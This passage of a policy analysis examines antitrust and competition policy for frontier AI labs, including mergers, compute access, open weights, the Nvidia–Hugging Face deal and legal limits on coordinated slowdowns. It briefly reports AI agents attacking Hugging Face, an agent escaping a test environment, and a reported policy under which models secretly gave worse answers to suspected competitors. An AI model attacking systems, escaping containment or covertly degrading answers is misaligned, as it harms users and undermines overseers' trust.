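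Corrigan's best evidence is a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. AT&T had also kept the answering machine and other inventions off the market for fear of harming its own business. But Corrigan also cites research in which competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it, because firms with thin profits have less to spend on research. That matters more for frontier AI than for most industries because each new model costs so much. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* rejects counting firms, on the grounds that companies innovate to reshape markets. This argument is about the pace of progress and doesn't address the case for keeping several labs so that none can dominate.

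### Merger and partnership review

US law forbids a company to buy another's shares or assets if the deal may substantially lessen competition. The FTC and the Justice Department can ask a court to block such a deal, or sue to undo it afterwards. Merger review can stop a larger company from absorbing a lab, or a start-up that might become one, but it doesn't lower barriers to entry.

The cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to fit into this system because nobody bought a whole lab. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies to hand over information about the investments, and a year later its staff published a report that did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) stresses the report's account of cloud-for-equity deals, in which much of the investment returns to the cloud company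 as payment for computing. Such deals tie the most promising labs to the firms they might otherwise displace, and make it harder for other cloud providers and independent labs to compete. Sharma was still calling for lawsuits in July 2026.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify for review. It thought Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not taken control of it. The size test is a weakness because gaining influence over a lab is cheapest before the lab has much revenue.

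Sharma wants antitrust authorities to make the companies give up their stakes in one another. That would make the labs more independent, but it could cut off their funding. When the Justice Department proposed in the search case that Google sell its AI investments, Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise capital, and the Department dropped the idea in March 2025. Anthropic needs Google's money less now that it can sell shares to the public, so a gradual sale would probably do less harm than it would have then.

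Buyers can also avoid merger review by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) traces the practice to Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection in 2024. Google then made similar deals with Character.AI for $2.7 billion and Windsurf for $2.4 billion, and Nvidia made one with the chip designer Groq for $20 billion. An authority can still treat such a deal as a merger, as the CMA did with the Inflection deal before clearing it.

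Much also depends on who runs the antitrust agencies. In August 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and declined to say how many labs are enough, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). MacFarlane's *Paving the way for job losses* (2026) reports that Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have accused the Justice Department of "minimal review" of large mergers. They are the administration's opponents, but the law firm Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) also describes a federal preference for negotiated settlements. State attorneys general can sue on their own. Twelve challenged Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department had allowed it, but they settled for promises about the companies' conduct, and the merger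 closed.

### Limits on exclusive deals

A company can also shut out rivals by paying for exclusive distribution. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make Google the default. In his remedies ruling of 2 September 2025, he barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He included Gemini so that Google could not use the same tactic in AI. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but refused to make it sell Chrome.

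Google may still pay for a prominent position, as long as the contract is not exclusive. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts, including those for AI products, to one year, so rivals can bid every year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

These rules help a lab that has a good model but lacks customers. They do little for an organisation that can't afford to train a model, and the richest bidder may win every annual auction. They also don't stop a phone maker from choosing Google on merit or price. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its own AI models on Gemini for several years, but that deal supplies technology for Apple's products rather than distributing Google's app.

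The case also moved slowly. The government sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and the appeals were still running six years later. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called for forward-looking AI competition policy in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025). In *Too little, too late* (2026), they argued that after-the-fact enforcement can't keep up with technology markets.

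European authorities can act faster because they can order a company to suspend a practice while they investigate. Italy's competition authority did this in December 2025, when Meta was about to exclude rival chatbots from WhatsApp. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes wider action in Europe and the United States against companies that bundle AI with products people already use. It also reports that the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years.

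### Access to cloud computing and chips

A fair-access rule would make a cloud or chip company serve outside labs on the same terms as its own AI group and the labs it has invested in. The rule targets access to compute, which is probably the highest barrier to entry. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win the AI race because every developer needs more and more of what they sell. Ferguson, who is much less worried about the labs themselves, also sees the greatest danger in chips, power and construction.

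The United States has no such general rule, but its law already forbids some conduct of this kind. A company with market power may not use it to force buyers to take a second product. Justice Department officials have explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. If Nvidia did, a lab that preferred another company's network would wait longer for Nvidia's chips. The inquiry began under President Biden and had not produced a lawsuit as of that October 2026 report. Nvidia declined to comment.

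Equal terms help only buyers who can pay. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. A newcomer allowed to buy chips at Google's price still has to raise the money, and a supplier that offers everyone the same terms can reasonably prefer customers who commit for ten years. Fair access would therefore help a well-funded challenger such as Thinking Machines Lab much more than a university.

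### Public compute and a research commons

Governments can instead pay for the computers. The US National Science Foundation has piloted a National AI Research Resource since January 2024, which gives researchers time on machines that agencies and companies contribute. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips and about five megawatts of power, one two-thousandth of the power OpenAI plans for Stargate. The European Union has proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, which would be enough to train a serious model if one team could use a whole site.

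In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls for a research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. It would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and operational support. Konwinski compares today's leading labs to the telecommunications companies that might have closed the early internet, and argues that safety depends on outsiders being able to find mistakes. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and doesn't want openness at all costs.

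Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push it towards ideas they overlook. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. By a rough calculation from that rate, a commons with a tenth of a leading lab's compute might need about two years to train a model as good as the leader's present one (3^2.1 ≈ 10), or about one year if its own compute also tripled annually. DeepSeek did better when it matched GPT-5 after eight months with perhaps a seventh of the compute, so a commons with very good staff might too. It would still trail the leading labs unless it found a better method and kept it secret, which would defeat the purpose of a commons.

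A commons could also fail in more ordinary ways. A committee that has to satisfy many universities might divide the machine among hundreds of small projects that are useful but not near the frontier. A government that pays for the machine could also decide which research is acceptable. Outsiders with frontier-scale equipment could still test the private labs' safety claims, which may be a better reason to pay for the machine than the hope of adding a competitor.

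### Open weights and the July 2026 letter

Open-weight release lowers the model-access barrier by giving developers a trained model that nobody can later take away. A public dispute over whether governments should restrict such releases began in July 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

That month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share a letter from 25 companies that asked the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models, which people can download and modify. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) names Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face among them. The companies argued that such models widen access, encourage competition and give businesses more control. *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy*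 (Jolyen, 2026) reports that they also cited cybersecurity and technological independence.

Anthropic was not a signatory. Jolyen reports that it has advocated restrictions on certain advanced models because of safety and security risks. In February 2026, it had accused the Chinese labs Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argued then that copied models may lack the original's safeguards, and that releasing their weights spreads dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. In the policy agenda it published in June, OpenAI promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". Its listed priorities, which it calls incomplete, include nothing on mergers, exclusive contracts or open weights (OpenAI, 2026).

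Nvidia's position, like Anthropic's, suits its business. Open models bring Nvidia customers who need chips to run them, and those customers matter more as Google and OpenAI design their own processors. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since Anthropic wants limits on certain advanced models and the letter objects to undue limits. They disagree mainly about which models are dangerous enough to limit.

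Weights are the result of training, and having them doesn't give a company the means to train a new model. Somebody who downloads Kimi K3 can run it, adapt it to legal or medical work, sell a service based on it or use its answers to train a smaller model. They don't get the data, the training code, the failed experiments, the engineers or the chips for the next model. A thousand companies may build on the same weights, but they all have to wait for Moonshot to make a better model.

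Open-weight models could reduce the number of labs that train at the frontier. When a free model is four months behind the best one, a company whose own model is six months behind has little to sell. The weaker closed labs, which might otherwise have caught up, are therefore the most likely to lose money.

A rich sponsor can change this. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the coding start-up Poolside $6 billion for a licence as part of an effort to develop open AI in the United States. It has also invested in Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Money on that scale can help a lab train its own models, but it also makes the lab dependent on one company's strategy. People began to doubt Nvidia's strategy as soon as Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him eleven days later.

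The main objection to open weights is that people can misuse them. A lab that sells access to a model can watch for dangerous requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of these, and a skilled user can remove the model's refusals with a little further training. Supporters reply that criminals also misuse closed models, that defenders benefit from tools they can inspect and run privately, and that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to what people can already do.

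The reply is fairly convincing when an open model does only what older models already did. It is weaker when the model has a new and dangerous ability. If open models lag the best closed ones by a few months, software companies can use that time to fix the flaws the closed models find, but nobody can make people immune to a new virus that quickly. A rule that required testing the most capable models before release, and restricted the release of weights only for specific abilities of this kind, would preserve most of the benefit to competition. Chinese labs would not have to obey it, though, so Americans might build on Chinese models instead.

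### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where most developers find and share open models. Users had uploaded at least three million models and 500,000 datasets to the site, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia will pay shareholders about $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion to retain employees. On 4 December the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

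The two companies are not direct competitors, so market shares are of little use in judging this deal. The Justice Department has to determine whether Nvidia could use the platform against rivals and would profit from doing so. Its officials have asked whether the purchase would capture, in NDTV's words, "a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia could, for instance, make models run well on its own chips before AMD's, or study which rival chips developers were trying.

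The possible profit is large compared with the price. If we assume Nvidia keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, winning $21.5 billion of sales from other chipmakers would repay the full $12.9 billion price, even if Hugging Face became worthless. But Nvidia would risk driving developers away, since they can copy open models to another site fairly easily. European regulators relied on similar reasoning when they approved Microsoft's purchase of the code-sharing site GitHub in 2018.

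Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to all models, clouds and chips, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*). The Justice Department's main options under current law are to let the deal through, sue to block it, or turn Huang's promise into an enforceable settlement with an outside monitor. A settlement seems the most likely, since federal officials tend to favor them. The monitor could easily detect a ban on rival chips but would struggle to detect slightly slower support for them.

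Blocking the purchase would protect chipmakers and the people who use open models, but it would not produce another frontier lab. If it kept several chip suppliers in business, compute might become cheaper for every lab, though the effect would be slow and indirect.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Cursor let programmers choose between models from several labs, including xAI, which SpaceX also owned. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. It did not trust SpaceX to obey its terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated them by using OpenAI's models to help train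 its own.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could still have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud company. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

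A regulator could have done very little about the cutoff. American companies may generally choose their customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), with a narrow exception for a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. OpenAI was ending a profitable arrangement, but it is hard to describe as a monopolist when it supplied 5% of Cursor's traffic, and the admitted violation gave it a plausible business reason. The FTC can also challenge "unfair methods of competition", a broader standard, but it would have faced the same facts.

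The agencies had more power over SpaceX's purchase, which they could still sue to undo. They would have to show that SpaceX was likely to steer Cursor's users towards Grok and close the tool to other labs. So far SpaceX has kept it open to them. One argument against such a suit is that a merger that concentrates one part of the industry can add a competitor in another. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Musk combined models, data centres and distribution under one owner, and that combination makes SpaceXAI a plausible challenger to OpenAI and Anthropic.

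The dispute ended without a regulator intervening. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline. On 2 December, by which time SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, OpenAI announced a new agreement that has stronger protections and also covers its more capable Astra models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the price. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses that OpenAI wants revenue before it lists its shares and that SpaceX would like to rent it computing power. Nobody has confirmed either guess, but both would explain why two companies that distrust each other made a deal.

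In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that control of the underlying infrastructure will decide whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build future applications. Model providers can already restrict who builds on their models. Anthropic limited the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and cut off OpenAI's access two months later. According to Konwinski, Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 under which its models could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed it after researchers objected.

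Lawmakers could require labs to sell everyone access to their models on equal terms, with exceptions for real security threats. This would protect application firms but be much harder to apply to competing labs. Forcing a leader to sell to a follower would help the follower distill the leader's model and narrow the gap, but the leader might respond by keeping its best model off the market.

### If the boom ends in a bust

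All these policies assume that the present labs can survive. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the railroads' could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The comparison is fair. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of America's railroad track went bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into a few large systems.

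Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the public may benefit less from an AI bust than from earlier ones, because the conditions that once spread the benefits are missing. Bankrupt railroads left track that lasted for decades, whereas AI chips go out of date in a few years. The paper suggests that open-weight research might be what others can still use after a bust.

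The labs' contracts make a bust more dangerous for them. Some $498 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments are non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, so it would owe the money even if it no longer needed the computers. The immediate danger looks small, since Anthropic raised more in its IPO than falls due in the next twelve months. But if a lab failed to pay, its biggest creditors would include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are also its shareholders, competitors and most likely buyers.

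Antitrust law lets a company buy a failing competitor if the competitor would otherwise close and no buyer less harmful to competition will take it. Ferguson and a fellow commissioner wrote in a 2026 case about an Ohio hospital that "financial distress is not a blank check". According to The Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026), they expect the seller to approach a full set of buyers, treat them equally and seriously consider those that raise no competition problem. The hospital found a buyer with no other hospital in the area, but the only buyers able to afford a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars might already be in the industry.

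The usual market-share test would flag some of these purchases but not others. Suppose Google earned as much from AI models as OpenAI, which would put the three-firm HHI at about 3,570. If Google then bought OpenAI, the index would rise by about 1,460 points, far above the 100-point threshold for presuming a merger harmful. If the buyer were Microsoft, with perhaps 1% of the market from its own models, the index would rise by only about 54 points, so the Justice Department would have to argue instead that Microsoft would favour OpenAI in its cloud or its office software.

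Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that lawmakers should prepare before a crash. He bases his warning on the gap between trillions of dollars of planned investment and tens of billions of revenue. Revenue has grown very quickly since he spoke in April, so the gap is now smaller, but preparing would still take little effort. For example, regulators could decide in advance that a cloud company may lend to a failing lab but not take it over, and that a bankrupt lab should try to sell itself whole to an outsider before it splits up its chips and staff.

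### Which policies would add a frontier lab?

A policy adds a frontier lab only if it helps an organisation fund and train one leading model after another.

| Policy | Who gains most | Likely effect on the number of frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers between labs | Existing labs' customers | Prevents a loss, adds none |
| Unwinding cloud companies' stakes | Labs that can raise money elsewhere | Makes labs more independent, but could sink a weak one |
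| Banning exclusive distribution | Labs with good models and few users | Helps an existing lab survive |
| Fair access to cloud and chips | Well-funded challengers | Could add one or two |
| Public compute at today's scale | University researchers | None |
| A research commons with billions a year | Researchers and outside safety testers | Adds a close follower, possibly a frontier lab |
| Open-weight release | Users, application firms and followers | Little, unless a sponsor pays for training |
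| Equal access to labs' models | Application firms | None, unless competing labs may train on the answers |

Only fair access to compute and a very large commons have much chance of adding a lab, and neither would be quick. Nvidia estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion, and building one takes years. So for the next few years, the number of frontier labs will depend mostly on whether the existing ones stay separate and solvent. Merger law can influence that much more cheaply than either policy could add a lab.

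Policies that only add users and application firms make people less dependent on any one lab, but they don't add anyone who could train a rival system.

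## Can rival labs slow down together without shutting out competitors?

Having several labs at the frontier also keeps them racing. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves little, so a slowdown has to bind several labs at once. But an agreement among leading companies to release new products more slowly is close to what competition law exists to stop. It could also protect those companies from rivals about to catch up.

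### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, bans every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court will normally condemn the agreement without asking why they made it.

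The Justice Department can prosecute antitrust violations as crimes. The FTC, state attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win collect three times their losses. A friendly administration is therefore not enough to protect a lab.

The closest European rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" among its examples. Unlike the American per se rule, it lets companies try to justify even a serious restriction. They must show that the agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and preserves some competition. A standing exemption for joint research covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which would probably rule out an agreement between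 OpenAI and Anthropic.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. They reached the agreement in technical meetings about emissions. Cooperation on AI safety could fail in the same way if labs settled on a common standard and stopped trying to exceed it.

### Sharing findings, agreeing tests and delaying training

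A lab that tells its rivals how an agent escaped from a test environment is unlikely to break antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration under the rule of reason. The legal risk is that labs might also share prices, release dates or access to an unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, already runs an information-sharing arrangement for its members. In 2015, Congress exempted sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and Felstead favours a similar exemption for sharing information about dangers from frontier models.

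Agreeing on common tests is also fairly safe. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees the rule of reason for standard-setting bodies and for joint research under a contract. Participants that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. A test can still harm competition if it is very expensive to pass or suits its authors' models. Meta and Nvidia have made this kind of complaint about the largest labs' planned standards body. The Commission's guidelines address this by favouring standards that any competitor can help write and can use on fair terms.

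Agreeing to delay training is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once somebody has investigated and added safeguards. The legal risk depends on what makes the other labs stop:

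| Why the other labs stop | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They have a contract with one another | High, since a court may call it illegal per se |
| Each has its own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, with some case for the rule of reason |
| A law requires it | None |

Carrying out OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it might have been unlawful. OpenAI could have stopped competing without an agreement, but assisting the rival would have required one because the rival would have had to accept the help.

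Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a credible pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating. These same features would prove that the labs had an agreement. A vague understanding would be easier to defend in court, but the labs couldn't rely on it.

Safety may not be an acceptable defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, calling the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, concludes that hardly any safety argument could save an agreement once a court had classed it as a bare limit on output. It suggests that labs would be on firmer legal ground if they invested jointly in safety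 research and each set its own timetable. That approach gives up the common limit on speed, which produces most of the benefit in Gan's model.

Felstead is a little more hopeful. He thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. This distinction is weak because the engineers also claimed to be protecting the public. A better one may be that a pause after a failed test would be temporary and narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered every project whether or not anyone had found a danger.

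### Could the government give permission?

The Justice Department and the FTC could say that they would judge certain pauses by the rule of reason. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines would reassure labs about federal enforcement but would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Informal encouragement from officials would protect labs even less. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a price-fixing scheme even if officials knew of it and tacitly approved it.

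Congress could grant a real antitrust exemption. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 act to cover pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already protects companies that join voluntary government-sponsored agreements for national defence, and federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But that law exists mainly to help industry produce more, so it would be an awkward basis for a slowdown agreement.

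Labs can also lobby together for a law that would slow everyone, because American courts generally treat petitioning the government as lawful even when the aim is to hurt competitors. Antitrust law therefore pushes labs away from private agreements, which might restrain only the labs that sign them, and towards legislation that also binds their rivals. Such legislation is more legitimate, but it is also more effective at keeping newcomers out.

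### What the 2026 proposals asked for

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although all would gain from cooperating.

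Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The first step he proposed was for every frontier lab to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

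In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer went further. The labs might also limit training compute, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

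The third step was an agreement with China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would prevent some misuse, but the labs could still use the withheld models to build better ones. In October he suggested that rival labs test one another's models before release. This would go further than the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025. But a competitor would have a reason to exaggerate any faults it found, and it would learn early what the new model could do.

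On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Proposal | What labs would limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
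| Employees' statement, July | Automated AI development, worldwide | Governments |
| Amodei's first step | Nothing directly | Each lab, with evaluators reporting on it |
| Amodei's second step | Training compute, kinds of training, or AI's use in building AI | Labs in democratic countries, with government support |
| Amodei's third step | Anything from AI-assisted bioweapons to all frontier development | Governments, if they can verify compliance |
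| Musk's testing idea, October | Release of a model until rivals have tested it | The labs, unless they appoint a referee |
| White House accord | Nothing on speed | Nobody with legal power |

Only the employees' statement and Amodei's second and third steps would directly limit the pace of development. All of these would need a government to act, and Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax two days after Amodei's essay appeared.

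Amodei's first step has gone ahead, though less fully than he promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reports that evaluators have entered the labs but don't have an employee's full access, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Thezvi still considers the commitment a good one. But an evaluator who can't see the most valuable research may miss the start of a research feedback loop.

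### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this will make subscriptions worth less than they would otherwise be. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves to slow down, but not to a lab slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to labs asking the government for rules. Their lead lawyer also argues that private agreements between for-profit companies would make AI more dangerous. This worry is reasonable because the European carmakers' agreement made diesel exhaust dirtier than it had to be.

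The complaint relies heavily on public statements in which Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei on the day his essay came out. Agreeing with a proposal is different from agreeing to carry it out. Amodei asked for a waiver before any coordination that might need one, and giving evaluators access does not in itself limit output. Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He was discussing how to give the public confidence in safety, but the plaintiffs could cite the remark as a sign that the labs had started coordinating without permission. They would have a better case if the labs had then slowed down together, but Anthropic and Google kept announcing stronger models that autumn.

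Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, since a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. The labs also faced an industry-wide FTC inquiry, which an agency official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety, so it isn't evidence that the FTC objects to coordination.

### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Companies behind the leaders have a different objection, which would remain even if Congress legalised a slowdown. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He said his institute's model was about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best.

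Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the labs that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, advised people to be sceptical whenever a company seeks regulation that protects its market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, feared that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

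Most of these critics compete with the labs they are criticising, and Amodei had proposed slower progress, not a freeze. The proposal for a negotiated freeze with China came from Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. But slower progress can also preserve a lead. Suppose capability doubles every four months at every lab, and a follower is six months behind. The leader then has 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times the follower's capability. What happens over the next year depends on the rule:

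| Rule | Leader's progress in a year | Leader's capability relative to the follower's after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8-fold | 2.8 times |
| Everyone stops | None | 2.8 times |
| Everyone moves at half speed | 2.8-fold | 2.8 times |
| Nobody may pass the leader's present level | None | Equal after six months |
| Nobody may pass twice the leader's present level | 2-fold | Equal after ten months |

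In this example, a freeze doesn't widen the gap, and the follower wouldn't have closed it without one. Bellamy's objection is therefore strongest for a lab that is improving faster than the leaders. Epoch AI found no general narrowing of the gap between open and closed models in 2026, although an individual lab might be catching up.

A freeze on training would also leave the leaders' other advantages in place. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep building data centres, signing up customers and raising money, then use the extra chips once the freeze ended. That supports Frosst's point about compute and distribution. But a freeze would also stop the frequent model releases that partly explain why the leaders can charge more than their followers. If the rule didn't bind Chinese developers or other open-weight labs, it would help them catch up.

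### Who would pay for safety rules?

Trump dismissed the executives' warnings by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express points to the economist George Stigler's earlier answer that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares AI safety rules to an approval process for generic drugs so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market.

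The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which applies only to developers of highly capable models (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). The two main federal proposals of 2026 also focus on large developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in Congress by October.

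| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Duties rise with the developer's size | Under Anthropic's June framework, those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| When the government may stop a model | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
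| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Outside reviewers | Organisations with a government licence | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the labs may pay |

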